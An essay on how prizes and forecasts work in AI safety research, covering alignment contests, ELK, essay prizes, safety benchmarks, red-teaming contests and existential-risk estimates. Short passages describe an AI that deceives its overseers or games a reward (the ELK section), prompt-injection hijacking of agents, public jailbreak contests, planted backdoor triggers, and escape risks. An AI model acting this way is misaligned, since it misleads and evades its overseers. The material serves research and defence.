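Nobody can check a claim to have made human extinction less likely the way Chicago could retest a class with suspicious scores. Prizes in this field therefore tend to go to the work that a panel of judges thinks most useful. The best-documented prizes concern artificial intelligence, and several of their organisers have been frank about what went wrong.

### A prize that lost its entrants

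In November 2017 Zvi Mowshowitz and Vladimir Slepnev launched the AI Alignment Prize with money from the researcher Paul Christiano. They planned to give away $5,000. More than 40 entries arrived in two months. In *AI alignment prize winners and next round*, Mowshowitz, Slepnev and Christiano declared the contest a success and tripled the sum. The contest ran for three more rounds.

| Round | Entries | Winners | Prize money | Money per entry |
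|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 6 | $15,000 | $375 |
| 2 | 37 | 5 | $15,000 | $405 |
| 3 | 12 | 2 | $10,000 | $833 |
| 4 | 10 | 4 | $20,000 | $2,000 |

The last column makes the decline puzzling. As rivals drop out, each remaining entrant has a better chance of winning, so participation ought to level off. Yet hardly anyone entered the fourth round, even though an entry had a 40% chance of winning something and the average award was $5,000.

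Mowshowitz and Slepnev's *AI alignment prize round 4 winners* (2019) closed the contest. In the discussion below it, one of the organisers suggested that the early rounds had benefited from novelty. He thought the prize offered too little money and prestige, and that nobody would do good safety work for a chance at $5,000. Ten times the money might have helped, but he expected it to attract mostly bad entries. Prestige worked better as an incentive, but it shrank as the number of entries fell. The main burden was on the organisers' time, and he admitted that running a project that had stopped growing wasn't fun.

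Entrants gave another explanation. Some had looked at the winning work and decided they could not match it. One said he felt this way in the second round and would probably have stopped if the prize had been his only motive. Others thought the money was going to established researchers for work they would have done anyway. This resembles the discouragement effect, except that the contestants compared themselves with past winners instead of a live leaderboard.

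The prize did get some work written. One winner said that without it she would probably not have written an essay setting out her research programme, or would have written it much later, because she disliked publishing anything without substantial theorems. Another participant considered writing more to win the money but did no extra work. These remarks come from a handful of people who cared enough to join the discussion, so they aren't enough to tell how much of the winning research the prize caused.

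Some of that research has lasted. One of the two top awards in the final round went to Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant for *Embedded Agency*, a source for the earlier account of Goodhart's law. The other went to Alexander Turner for a method of discouraging AI systems from having large side effects.

One defender of the contest thought the organisers had stopped too soon. If a few exceptional researchers produce most of the value, they may need more than a year to notice that a reliable reward exists and to acquire the skills to win it. On this view, giving money to established people at the start is a way to build trust. The organiser instead concluded from the comments that beginners need gradual rewards, and that a flat subsidy for studying and mentoring might work better than a competition.

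### Judging by counterexample

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a small organisation that Christiano went on to lead, ran a very different contest in early 2022, on a problem called eliciting latent knowledge (ELK). Suppose an AI system guards a diamond and predicts what the security camera will show. A thief steals the diamond and hacks the camera so that the picture still looks normal. The AI may have worked out that the diamond is missing. But if people trained it by rewarding answers that looked right to them, it may have learned to give whatever answer a person watching the screen would believe. ARC wanted a training method that would make the AI report what it knows.

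The Alignment Research Center (ARC) published a list of situations in which known methods fail. Under the rules in its *Prizes for ELK proposals*, a proposal earned at least $5,000 if it survived all of them, which meant ARC would have to think of a new way to break it. A proposal that was new to ARC and either very promising or hard to break could earn $50,000.

Several entrants, for example, suggested rewarding answers that change with what is going on inside the AI. An honest AI will answer differently depending on whether the diamond is safe or stolen, while one that imitates a human viewer will give the same answer in both cases because the picture is the same. ARC replied that a dishonest AI could earn the same reward by varying its answers at random. Since that objection was already on the list, the best proposals of this type received only an honourable mention.

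The Alignment Research Center (ARC) received 197 proposals and paid $274,000, in 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honourable mentions of $1,000 each. Nobody won $50,000. Several entries contained tricks or counterexamples that were new to the judges, but most explored approaches that ARC had already considered. About 90% of them fell into a few families, so ARC paid many people to rediscover similar ideas. Contestants who work separately are likely to duplicate each other's work, although ARC tried to limit this by publishing counterexamples during the contest.

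The rule about counterexamples made the judging more objective, but still imprecise. ARC said that it had applied slightly different standards in the two halves of the contest, had surely made mistakes, and had no time to correct them. One entrant insisted that the published objection did not apply to his idea. A judge acknowledged misremembering the proposal and possibly misunderstanding it too.

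Holden Karnofsky's *Consider trying the ELK contest* explains that the Alignment Research Center (ARC) ran the contest mostly to find people it might hire. Karnofsky, a philanthropist on ARC's board, submitted proposals that would have earned $15,000 if he had been eligible, according to ARC's *ELK First Round Contest Winners*. He had little background in machine learning and estimated that he had spent 20 to 30 hours in total. An employer would want to find an outsider who can get that far in a week, even if his idea fails. A contest run to find hires can succeed without solving anything, but only the organiser can tell whether it has, by looking at whom it hired and how they turned out.

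After the contest, a member of the Alignment Research Center (ARC) put the chance of a complete solution to the research problem at about one in three and expected significant progress within a year. ARC later published a paper on a mathematical question that had become central to its approach. The paper shows that the work continued, but not that the contest entries contributed to it. A later reviewer credited ELK with getting many people to think about the same problem at once, and believed the problem was still unsolved.

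### Paying for a changed mind

In September 2022 the Future Fund, a philanthropic fund backed by the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, offered prizes of $15,000 to $1.5 million for analysis that changed its beliefs about AI. It was spending heavily on the subject and wanted to know quickly if it had made a mistake.

Beckstead, who worked at the fund, published his own probabilities as the starting point. He gave a 20% chance that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do any job a person can, would arrive by 2043. If it arrived by 2070, he gave a 15% chance that people would lose control of it and suffer an existential catastrophe. Anyone who moved the 15% down to 7% or up to 35% would win $500,000. Moving it below 3% or above 75% would earn $1.5 million.

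The goal is an accurate belief, but entrants are scored on how far they move the judge. Suppose a researcher finds two new pieces of evidence, one that divides the odds of catastrophe by three and one that doubles them. If she reports both, the judge's estimate should fall from 15% to about 10.5%, which isn't enough to win the $500,000. If she leaves out the second, his estimate falls to 5.6%, and she wins. A sensible judge will suspect omissions and discount what he reads, but then he will also discount an honest essay.

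The thresholds gave entrants who only wanted the money a reason to argue that the danger was small, because lowering the estimate enough to win took weaker evidence than raising it. Lowering it to 7% takes evidence that is 2.3 times as likely if the catastrophe won't happen as if it will. Raising it to 35% takes evidence that is 3.1 times as likely if the catastrophe will happen as if it won't. For the $1.5 million prize, the ratios are 5.7 for lowering the estimate and 17 for raising it.

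Research that confirmed the fund's estimate could win much less. A researcher who spent six months checking the 15% and found it about right could not win either of the largest prizes. She could have tried for one of the smaller awards, or for $200,000 if she produced the new standard reference on the question. Yet her work might have changed what the fund did, because if it knew that its estimate would probably hold up, it could spend faster instead of saving money in case it changed its mind.

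Beckstead acknowledged in a footnote that the contest might encourage people to hold views unlike the fund's, and said this was hard to avoid. When a reader proposed also paying for evidence that made the fund's views more secure, the organisers answered that this would complicate the rules. They also thought the best test of a belief was to see the strongest arguments against it. That is reasonable if people send in their strongest honest arguments, but the payment rule makes it doubtful that they will.

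*Impactful Forecasting Prize results and reflections* (2022) describes a smaller contest earlier that year, in which a judge gave $1,500 to an analysis of whether genetic engineering would raise IQ by at least 10 points by 2050. The analysis moved his forecast only from 56% to 50%, but he was much more confident in the new figure.

The Future Fund also arranged for independent superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting shorter-term events, to review some of the entries. They could recommend a prize for an essay that the fund had wrongly passed over, which protected entrants from a judge who refused to admit a mistake. They could not remove winners, so their review did not protect the judge from a misleading essay.

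None of these arrangements was properly tested, because FTX went bankrupt while the Future Fund's contest was still open. The fund's staff resigned, and Beckstead later wrote that the prizes would very probably never be paid. People who had spent weeks on an essay received no grants for their work, unlike John Harrison, whose research the Board of Longitude had funded.

### The Open Philanthropy contest

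Open Philanthropy (since renamed Coefficient Giving), a larger and more durable funder, took up the idea with less prize money. Open Philanthropy (2023) offered six prizes totaling $225,000 for essays on the same two questions. Changing a judge's beliefs counted for 67% of the marks, and clarifying the concepts involved for the rest.

The contest kept its judges anonymous so that entrants couldn't tailor essays to one person's opinions. It also chose judges who disagreed. Their estimates of the chance of catastrophe, if AGI arrived by 2070, ranged from about 5% to 50%. This range removes some of the pressure to argue in one direction, because evidence that confirms one judge's view can change another's. An essay that convinces every judge the right figure is 20% raises the lowest estimate by 15 points and lowers the highest by 30.

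Schukraft (2023), in *Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest*, lists six winning essays chosen from 135, including "Deceptive Alignment is <1% Likely by Default". Open Philanthropy acknowledged that the winning essays were more sceptical of AI risk than its own staff were, and thought this natural because it had asked for challenges to its views. It added that the essays had not changed the judges' views very much.

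Some readers were alarmed because they took the list as a sign that the funder was losing interest in AI risk. Others complained that the judges had called some arguments in the winning essays much more convincing than others without saying which. Readers therefore could not learn from the results what had been persuasive, and researchers could not tell what to work on next. Schukraft also conceded that a different panel could reasonably have picked different winners.

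A judge who picks the essay that changes his mind most, out of 135, will tend to pick one that is more persuasive than its evidence deserves, just as the highest score in a large contest tends to include a lot of luck. After announcing the result, he should probably move back a little toward his earlier view. The contest is more useful for finding arguments worth examining than for setting the funder's probabilities.

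### Paying for tests and attacks

Safety benchmarks give judges something more concrete to assess than an essay. The Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, ran the SafeBench competition from March 2024 to February 2025 with $250,000 from Schmidt Sciences. Its *AI Safety Newsletter #53* reports nearly 100 submissions and eight winners, three of which received $50,000 each and five $20,000 each. Judges considered how clearly each benchmark assessed safety, how beneficial progress on it would be, and how easy it was to score.

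Cybench, one of the winners, is a set of 40 professional-level hacking tasks. By the time it won, the American and British AI safety institutes and the AI company Anthropic had already used it to help test advanced models. That is better evidence of usefulness than exists for most safety prizes, but because the use came before the award, it is unclear what the prize added. Another winner, AgentDojo, tests whether outsiders can hijack an AI agent by hiding instructions in the data it reads. According to Invariant Labs' *AgentDojo wins $50,000 prize in the SafeBench competition*, its developers had released it in 2024 and presented it at a major conference that year. The rules allowed this because the contest had opened before the release. The money may have encouraged some teams to start, but for benchmarks like these it seems to have worked at least partly as a recognition prize.

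Attacks are even easier to verify. In spring 2025 the security company Gray Swan and the UK AI Security Institute invited the public to make AI agents do 44 harmful things. Gray Swan (2025) counted 1.8 million attempts in a month, of which 62,000 succeeded, and paid out $171,800, or less than three dollars per success. Researchers then built a benchmark from the best attacks, which the Center for AI Safety says can reliably get leading models to pursue many kinds of harmful goals. Gray Swan evidently thinks the format works, since Kahn (2026), in *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*, reports a new version with $300,000 in prizes.

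A contest like this can show that a model is unsafe far more easily than it can show that one is safe. One successful attack proves that a weakness exists, but even after a million failed attempts, the next contestant may succeed with something nobody had thought of.

ndurner's *Safety evaluation competition on OpenAI gpt-oss concluded* describes a 2025 contest to find flaws in a model that OpenAI had released for anyone to download. The contest drew more than 600 submissions despite the slim odds of winning. In another contest, Jane Street, a trading firm, and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel offered $50,000 to whoever could find the secret trigger they had planted in a model. Since the sponsors knew the trigger, nobody could dispute who had found it.

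The charity SFC is offering $5 million to $20 million for inspections in which one leading AI company helps check a rival's safety before the rival deploys a system, according to *公益组织SFC设立ISPA前沿AI实验室互审奖金* (杨, 2026), a report on the Chinese site DoNews. An independent auditor starts and supervises each inspection and hires the rival company as a contractor. The prize was announced in October 2026. The investor Jaan Tallinn will give at least $5 million, and up to $5 million more if other funders put in twice that additional amount.

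The checks target dangers such as an AI escaping from the laboratory or somebody stealing it. It will be easy to verify that an inspection took place, but much harder to judge whether it was thorough. Two companies that expect to inspect each other also have a reason to be lenient, so the thoroughness of the checks will depend a lot on the auditor.

### Which problems suit a prize

If the difficulty of checking a solution matters this much, funders should look for parts of the field where checking is easy. In one proposal, a supporter of AI safety prizes sorts parts of the field roughly by how easy solutions are to check.

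| Field | A possible prize | Can judges verify success? |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware that verifies how people use computing power | A device that lets a data centre run existing AI models but not train new ones | Well, since engineers can specify cost and performance in detail |
| AI control (limiting the harm an untrustworthy AI can do) | A weak model that catches a stronger one's malicious actions, with a set reliability and computing budget | Fairly well, if the test resembles real use |
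| Interpretability (working out what happens inside a model) | Finding a hidden trigger | Well for some puzzles, but researchers may lose interest in the method a prize specifies |
| Alignment theory | A grand prize for solving alignment | Poorly, because experts would have to agree that somebody had solved it |
| Policy | A prize for the best proposal | Poorly, because judging an idea can be harder than having it |

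Verification hardware is best suited to prizes because funders can specify exactly what they want before anyone builds it. A funder could pay for the first working prototype, or promise to buy a fixed number of devices, as in an advance market commitment. But a device that passes the funder's tests might not survive a government determined to defeat it, so the funder would also need to pay people to attack the device.

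ELK suggests that a problem whose answers are hard to check can be made easier to check. ARC took a question in alignment theory and rewarded partial answers that anyone could try to break. This meant narrowing the question, and a proposal that survived every known objection might still have been wrong. Ranking problems by how easily entries can be judged also doesn't show which problem matters most. A funder who only ran contests that are easy to judge could end up with excellent hardware but no progress on alignment.

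Some people would instead keep the criteria as vague as possible. They argue that a prize for "the best forum post" lets people write down their most interesting ideas, whereas detailed criteria make them compromise to fit. This might work for a small contest meant to find unexpected insights. But when a lot of money is at stake, entrants will try to guess what the judges already like.

### The case for much larger prizes

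The Future Fund wanted a bold test of whether prizes could absorb large amounts of money. In 2022 a Rethink Priorities researcher spent about 16 hours assessing an alignment prize of $10 million to $1 billion. The prize was meant to attract mathematicians, philosophers and computer scientists who had never considered the problem. The researcher was mildly in favour, but only if the contest was run very well.

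The estimate of its benefits starts from the Millennium Prizes, which offer $1 million for each of seven famous mathematical problems. Rethink Priorities supposed that these had drawn about 7 million hours of research in 20 years, a figure it got by multiplying someone else's guess for one problem by seven. A reasonably successful alignment prize might then attract a fortieth as much, or 175,000 hours. At that level of effort, a $1 billion prize would cost about $5,700 per hour of research, and a $100 million prize about $570.

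These figures overstate the likely cost, because the sponsor pays only if somebody wins. If a $1 billion prize had a 5% chance of success, the expected payment would be $50 million, or about $290 an hour. The figures probably overstate the benefit too. If 7 million hours went into prizes worth $7 million in total, the prize money came to about a dollar an hour, which can't have been the main attraction. Mathematicians had good reasons to work on these problems before anyone offered a prize, since solving one would make their career, and no question in alignment has that kind of standing.

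Rethink Priorities identified the lack of a suitable question as the main obstacle. Karnofsky, whose thinking it drew on, wanted a task that bears on the hardest part of alignment and that outsiders can take up without adopting an unusual worldview. He thought at most five people were doing the comparisons between research programmes needed to find one. A sponsor who commits money before looking for a question may send many talented people in the wrong direction.

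Supporters of prizes also point to investment returns. A donor who sets aside $1 million and earns 20% a year will have about $2.5 million after five years, so a prize can promise more than a grant paid today. By then, AI systems might also be able to help judge the entries. But researchers need income in the meantime, and a solution is worthless if it arrives after the catastrophe it was meant to prevent.

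The sums have been small so far. The AI Alignment Prize, ELK, Open Philanthropy's 2023 awards, SafeBench and the 2025 Gray Swan contest paid out about $1.06 million in total. By comparison, UK AISI has put together £27 million in grants for alignment research, and its first round supported 60 recipients. Results from contests of a few hundred thousand dollars don't rule out that a far larger one would work, but they suggest that its sponsor should first find out whether people stay away for lack of money.

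### What entrants stand to lose

A critic of the growing number of prizes among effective altruists listed several ways these prizes fail. The sum is often too small to justify the work. Even when it is large enough, most people sensibly dislike gambling with their income, and many have no savings to live on while they prepare an entry. Organisers think they have explained what they want when they haven't. And the judges may not evaluate a good entry the way the entrant expected.

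The critic's first remedy is to calculate what an entrant can expect to earn. For an average entrant, this is roughly the prize money divided by the number of entries.

| Contest | Entries | Prize money | Average per entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| ELK | 197 | $274,000 | $1,391 |
| Open Philanthropy essays | 135 | $225,000 | $1,667 |
| SafeBench | About 100 | $250,000 | About $2,500 |

For someone who spent 25 hours on an ELK proposal, that is about $56 an hour, which isn't bad. But four people who work full-time for three months on a benchmark for SafeBench put in roughly 1,900 hours and can expect $1.30 for each hour. Nobody would build a benchmark at that rate, so SafeBench depended on people whose universities or employers were already paying them.

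The critic would also raise the prize when the sum looks too low, give promising teams money to start, and pay for smaller milestones and honourable mentions so that fewer people leave with nothing. ARC gave feedback on rough outlines and paid something for more than a quarter of the proposals. *Amazon Nova AI Challenge* describes a 2025 contest in which Amazon went further, choosing ten university teams and funding them to compete in making and breaking safeguards for AI systems that write software. Start-up money brings back the problem of choosing recipients in advance, but the funder only has to find ten plausible teams rather than pick the eventual winner.

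The last remedy is for organizers to spend more time deciding what the contest is for and explaining that to entrants. This costs less than raising the prize and might have spared ARC a lot of proposals it had already considered.

A sponsor's accounts don't include the work that goes into losing entries. An earlier Open Philanthropy contest asked for new causes to support and drew 143 entries. One reader roughly estimated that if each took 27 hours to write and 1.4 hours to judge, the contest used about two years of full-time work. Others thought this was time well spent, because 143 people will notice more than one person employed for two years. They may be right about a search for new causes, but the argument is weaker when most entrants arrive at the same few ideas, as they did for ELK.

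One person said he rarely entered public contests because he feared that publishing something poor would hurt his reputation. Another replied that newcomers have less reputation to lose and more to gain. If so, a public prize may be better at attracting beginners than established researchers from other fields, who would risk looking foolish.

### Paying for work after the fact

Retroactive funding avoids some of these problems by paying for work that already exists and has turned out to be useful. The funder doesn't have to write a target in advance or guess who will succeed. ARC did this on a small scale in the ELK contest, giving four people $5,000, $3,000, $2,000 and $1,000 for ideas they had proposed before it opened. Alongside its essay contest, Open Philanthropy gave the Forecasting Research Institute $75,000 for a forecasting tournament it had not specifically funded. Open Philanthropy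 called the results the best recent challenge to its views on AI.

Neither payment could affect the work it rewarded. Retroactive funding changes what people do only if they expect more of it, so a funder has to keep paying long enough for somebody to start a six-month project in the hope of selling the result. One participant in the AI Alignment Prize discussion suggested awarding money whenever a piece of work passed a certain standard, minus any salary or grant the author had already received for it. A productive researcher might then be able to live on prizes.

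An impact certificate is meant to help people who need money before a prize is paid. It is a tradable claim to the credit for a project, including any payment a funder later makes for it. Suppose a researcher needs $30,000 for six months' work, and an investor thinks there is a one-in-five chance that a charity will pay $200,000 for the result. The certificate is then worth $40,000 on average, so the investor can buy it for $30,000 and expect a profit. The researcher has money to live on during the work, the investor bears the risk that the project fails, and the charity pays only if it succeeds.

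All of this depends on the charity still existing and keeping the same priorities. If the investor sees an even chance that it will have closed or changed them, the certificate is worth only $20,000 and the researcher gets nothing. The collapse of FTX makes this a reasonable worry. The payments by ARC and Open Philanthropy involved no investors, so they show that a funder can recognise useful work afterwards, but not that anyone would finance it beforehand.

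Like prizes, certificates also have the fault that they reward good outcomes without penalising harmful ones. Suppose a project has an even chance of doing $200,000 of good or $500,000 of harm. On average it does $150,000 of harm, so nobody should start it. But its certificate is worth $100,000 on average, because the owner receives $200,000 if the project goes well and nothing if it goes badly. A funder can reduce this problem by judging whether the project was a good bet when it began, and refusing to pay for bad bets that happened to turn out well. She then has to estimate the risk of harms that never happened, and investors have to trust her to do it consistently.

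### Speeding up dangerous capabilities

Harm is a real possibility in AI, where work on safety can also make systems more powerful. Rethink Priorities worried that a large prize would attract brilliant people to AI without giving them a good understanding of its dangers. Some of them might then move on to building stronger systems. The ability to find security flaws can help attackers as well as defenders, so a contest that collects thousands of successful attacks needs to be careful about which it publishes.

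Organisers have tried to write rules that avoid rewarding dangerous work. The Center for AI Safety required SafeBench entries to separate safety clearly from general capability, and reviewed case by case whether to release material about dangerous abilities. The Future Fund would not reward any analysis it thought harmful to publish. These rules can stop a prize from paying for the most obviously dangerous entries, but they can't control what entrants learn or do next. Someone could also use a benchmark of hacking tasks to train a model to hack better.

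Safety prizes also compete for attention with contests that reward capability directly. Observer's *Defense Tech Startup Anduril Launches ‘AI Grand Prix’ to Recruit Top Engineers* (2026) describes a $500,000 contest to build self-flying racing drones, with a possible job at a weapons company for the top performer, and mentions the $1 million ARC Prize for AI reasoning. More than 1,000 people or teams had signed up for the drone race by January. Success in the race is easy to explain because everyone can see which drone finishes first.

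## Running numbers for existential risk

A prize contest rewards a few pieces of work and then closes. Someone who wants to steer a whole field for years might prefer a public number that rises when the danger grows and falls when useful work succeeds. Some people have tried to estimate the chance of catastrophe. Others track things that are easier to observe, such as AI companies' safety practices or their models' scores on tests of dangerous skills.

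### Estimates of the probability

The philosopher Toby Ord published some of the best-known estimates in his 2020 book *The Precipice*. For the hundred years from 2021, he put the chance of an existential catastrophe at about 10% from AI, 3% from engineered pandemics and 0.1% from nuclear war. These are his own judgements, because humans have never gone extinct and so there is no past rate to calculate from.

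Before Ord's book, people often quoted an informal 2008 survey of catastrophic-risk researchers, which apparently had only 13 participants. In *Database of existential risk estimates*, the forum user MichaelA (2020) guessed that most of his readers had seen the survey's figures, and he believed the figures had contributed to his own change of career. He expected people to repeat Ord's figures in the same way, perhaps for another dozen years.

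He worried that people who see only one or two estimates would anchor on them and pass them on as their own. Suppose ten researchers would each have put the risk from AI at 2%. They read Ord's estimate of 10%, and each moves halfway towards it. A survey of the ten now gives 6%, which looks like independent support for a high figure, although the whole increase came from Ord's estimate.

MichaelA therefore collected every estimate he could find, hoping that a wide range of numbers would sway readers' own estimates in different directions. He also offered a blank spreadsheet where people could record their estimates before seeing anyone else's. He warned that most estimates came from people who were already especially concerned about these risks, and that it was often unclear what they were estimating. When a reader suggested adding the physicist Frank Tipler's remark that humans "will be wiped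 out this century", he entered it without a number because he couldn't tell whether Tipler meant a chance above 50%.

Metaculus, a public forecasting website, comes closer to a running score because its users can revise their forecasts at any time. The site combines the forecasts, giving more weight to people with good track records. Between June 2022 and September 2023, its estimate of the chance that AI would nearly wipe out humanity by 2100 rose from 1.56% to 3.39%. Forecasters had clearly become more worried, but it is much harder to establish whether the second estimate was more accurate.

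### Why survival can't check the number

If a weather forecaster gives a 70% chance of rain on a hundred days, anyone can check the forecasts by counting how many of those days were wet. An estimate of humanity's chance of surviving the century can't be checked this way, because there is only one outcome to count.

A century without extinction is weak evidence even that someone has halved the risk, and still weaker evidence for choosing between two close estimates. Suppose one expert puts the yearly risk of extinction at 0.20% and another at 0.19%. The first should expect humanity to survive the next 100 years with probability 0.998¹⁰⁰, or 0.819, and the second with probability 0.827. Survival would favor the second estimate by a likelihood ratio of only about 1.01. Yet the difference matters a great deal, because a project that lowered the yearly risk from 0.20% to 0.19% would save humanity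 in nearly one century out of every hundred.

Waiting longer doesn't solve the problem. The ratio would take about 30,000 quiet years to reach 20, and if either expert is right, humanity will almost certainly not last that long.

Paying forecasters for accuracy doesn't solve it either. Forecasting tournaments usually rely on a proper scoring rule, which is a formula under which people expect the best score if they report what they really believe. A common one pays the logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to whatever happened. If she believes that an event has probability *q* and reports *p*, her expected score is:

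*q·log(p) + (1 − q)·log(1 − p)*

Raising *p* improves the first term and worsens the second. The two effects balance when *q/p = (1 − q)/(1 − p)*, which is true only if *p = q*. With extinction, nobody is left to be paid if the event happens, so the first term disappears:

*(1 − q)·log(1 − p)*

This gets worse as *p* rises, so the best report is *p* = 0, whatever the forecaster believes. The table shows expected scores, using natural logarithms, for someone who believes the chance is 10%. Scores closer to zero are better.

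| Report | Ordinary event | Extinction |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | Infinitely bad | 0 |
| 5% | −0.346 | −0.046 |
| 10% | −0.325 | −0.095 |
| 20% | −0.362 | −0.201 |

A Metaculus user made this point half-jokingly, advising others to give extinction by 2100 the lowest probability the site allows. Another user thought the temptation to do so was negligible, because a forecaster would collect the points only if they were alive in 2100 (a 1% chance), the site still existed (6%), and they still cared (15%), which together comes to about one chance in 10,000. That is a fair reply, but it also means the points give forecasters almost no reason to be accurate. The temptation to report too low a number is much more serious for a question about extinction in the next five years.

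### Predicting other forecasters

Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, proposed reciprocal scoring, a way to score such forecasts without waiting for the outcome. An organiser randomly divides forecasters with excellent records into two teams. Each team predicts the other's median forecast, for example on the chance of an engineered pandemic in the next 25 years. The organiser can then score both teams within days.

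The idea is that if a team expects its rivals to study the question carefully and answer honestly, it can best predict their answer by doing the same. The reward then encourages the same behaviour as an ordinary proper scoring rule. The organiser can also use the method on questions with no objective answer, such as which of two policies would lower the risk more.

But the teams could also score well without honest study, by agreeing on a number in advance or by each making a lazy guess and expecting the other to do the same. Karger and colleagues want rules that make such strategies impractical or unattractive. That should be possible for open collusion, but two teams that never communicate can still coordinate on a famous number. If each team expects the other to repeat Ord's 10%, both will score well by writing 10%, whatever they believe.

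A forecaster who has evidence that the others lack has a similar problem. Suppose it leads her to estimate 20%, but she expects the other team to say 5%. She will score best by reporting 5%. The method can therefore discourage people from reporting the evidence that a funder would most want.

Its inventors accept that it measures agreement between people rather than truth. They call it a "silver standard" and would use it alongside questions whose answers will be known within a few years, such as whether AI has begun to displace office workers. Their earlier research found that people who are good at one kind of prediction tend to be good at the other, at least over short periods. No one knows whether that holds for a question about 2100.

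### The 2022 persuasion tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute tried some of these ideas in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022. Some of the 169 participants were experts in areas such as AI, nuclear war and biological threats. The rest were superforecasters, whose records came from questions that resolve within about two years. *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* describes four stages of forecasting and discussion. The organisers offered money for accurate forecasts and for explanations that made other people's forecasts more accurate. They also tested bonuses for people who wrote persuasive explanations and correctly predicted what others would say.

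As Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* explains, the experts' knowledge and the superforecasters' skill were supposed to bring the two groups together on good estimates. The results in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* were far apart:

| Chance by 2100 | Median expert | Median superforecaster |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe (at least a tenth of humanity dies within five years) | 20% | 9% |
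| Human extinction | 6% | 1% |

The groups disagreed most about AI and least about nuclear war. For extinction, the superforecasters put the risk from AI at 0.38%, from nuclear war at 0.074% and from engineered pathogens at 0.01%. They therefore thought nuclear war was about seven times as dangerous as engineered pathogens, whereas Ord had put the engineered pandemics about 30 times higher. (His figures cover existential catastrophe, which is broader than extinction.)

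After four months of discussion, neither side had materially changed the other's views. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) suggests that people look for evidence that confirms their views when they are unlikely to be proved wrong. As support, it reports that the participants most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the next few years. They also overestimated how worried everyone else was.

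Participants offered more ordinary explanations. One spent about 90 minutes on a single initial forecast about pandemics, then waited more than a week for feedback, by which time he had forgotten the details. His team had a dozen members, most of them anonymous. Another participant wanted to discuss disagreements in calls instead of comment threads. About half of the experts (51%) dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. If the format was to blame, a better one might still bring people closer together. But Open Philanthropy's essay contest didn't change its judges' views very much either, even though entrants had as much space as they needed to make their case.

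The experts were also not a representative sample of their professions. About 42% of them had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, and many effective altruists were already concerned about existential risk.

Forecasters who were best at predicting other people's answers gave lower estimates of every risk. This doesn't show that the low estimates are more accurate, because someone could be right about the danger from AI and wrong about how many people agree. The finding fits the pattern that Karger and Rosenberg's team describe, in which the most worried people assumed that others shared their worry.

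The wording of a question can also change the answer. In a separate survey, members of the public estimated extinction risk to be about a million times lower when they answered in odds, such as 1 in 10,000, than in percentages. One reader suspected that the cause was the examples of rare events that came with the odds question. An employee of the institute expected a smaller effect among the tournament's participants, who were more used to probabilities. But even a hundredth of the effect would be a factor of 10,000, far more than the gap between the two groups.

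When the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* came out, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known answers. Superforecasters had badly underestimated AI progress. They gave a 2.3% chance to an AI system reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and experts gave it 8.6%. It happened in July 2025. Across four measures of AI progress, superforecasters gave the actual results an average probability of 9.7%, and experts gave them 24.6%.

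So far, a good record on short-term questions is almost no guide to whose extinction estimate to trust. The institute compared each person's accuracy with their estimates of long-term risk and found correlations that were all close to zero. The two groups' overall accuracy was nearly identical. Both expected much faster progress on green hydrogen and carbon capture than occurred, the experts by a wider margin. Individual forecasters did no better than a rule that predicted no change.

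### Pricing a reduction in risk

A funder comparing projects needs to know how high the existential risk is and how much each project would lower it. Some effective altruists measure the reduction in basis points, or hundredths of a percentage point. A smaller unit, the microdoom, is a one-in-a-million chance of existential catastrophe, so a basis point is 100 microdooms.

Suppose that AI safety research as a whole will remove a tenth of the risk from AI, and that a $1 million project will contribute a thousandth of that. With Ord's 10% as the risk, the project prevents:

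*0.10 × 0.1 × 0.001 = 0.00001*

That is 10 microdooms, at $100,000 each. With the superforecasters' 0.38%, the same project prevents 0.38 microdooms, at about $2.6 million each.

When a funder compares two AI projects, the starting estimate of the risk from AI cancels out, but when she compares projects on different dangers, it can determine which project ranks higher. Suppose a nuclear project would remove a thousandth of the risk from nuclear war, and an AI project with the same budget would remove one part in 20,000 of the risk from AI. The AI project would remove more risk only if the risk from AI were more than 20 times the risk from nuclear war.

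| Microdooms prevented | Ord's figures | Superforecasters' figures |
|---|---|---|
| AI project | 5 | 0.19 |
| Nuclear project | 1 | 0.74 |

The AI project is five times as good as the nuclear project on Ord's figures, but the nuclear project is about four times as good on the superforecasters' figures. A funder who chose by microdooms would mostly be choosing whose estimates to believe, even though the result would look like a measurement of the projects.

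Adding up people's contributions can also count the same reduction in risk twice. Suppose a researcher and her funder were both indispensable to a project that prevented 10 microdooms. Each can truthfully claim that the risk would have been 10 microdooms higher without them, so a running total would come to 20. If the organiser also paid people for each microdoom they claimed, she would be rewarding them for being optimistic about their own work, and nobody could show afterwards that a claim had been too high.

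The unit is more useful for setting out an argument. A critic may accept the 10% but reject the claim that one project supplies a thousandth of the field's results. That claim is easier to discuss than a general statement that the project is important.

### The Doomsday Clock

The *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* has used a symbolic clock since 1947 to show how close humanity is to destroying itself, with midnight standing for catastrophe. The magazine's Science and Security Board sets the hands each year after consulting a Board of Sponsors that includes eight Nobel laureates. In January 2026 it moved them forward by four seconds to 85 seconds before midnight, the closest they have ever been (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, *It is now 85 seconds to midnight*, 2026).

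The statement gives many reasons, including the approaching end of the last major treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear weapons, record carbon dioxide levels, the possibility of mirror bacteria and the military use of AI. Its board doesn't publish a formula for turning these into seconds. According to UChicago News' *Doomsday Clock ticks down to 85 seconds to midnight in 2026* (2026), the hands move based on whether anyone has taken steps to address the threats.

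The Clock is therefore a panel's judgment of the year's events, not an estimate of probability. The move from 89 seconds to 85 doesn't mean that the risk rose by 4.5%. Because the Clock combines every danger into a single figure, it also doesn't show which problem to work on. If a new treaty made nuclear war less likely while AI became more dangerous, the hands might not move.

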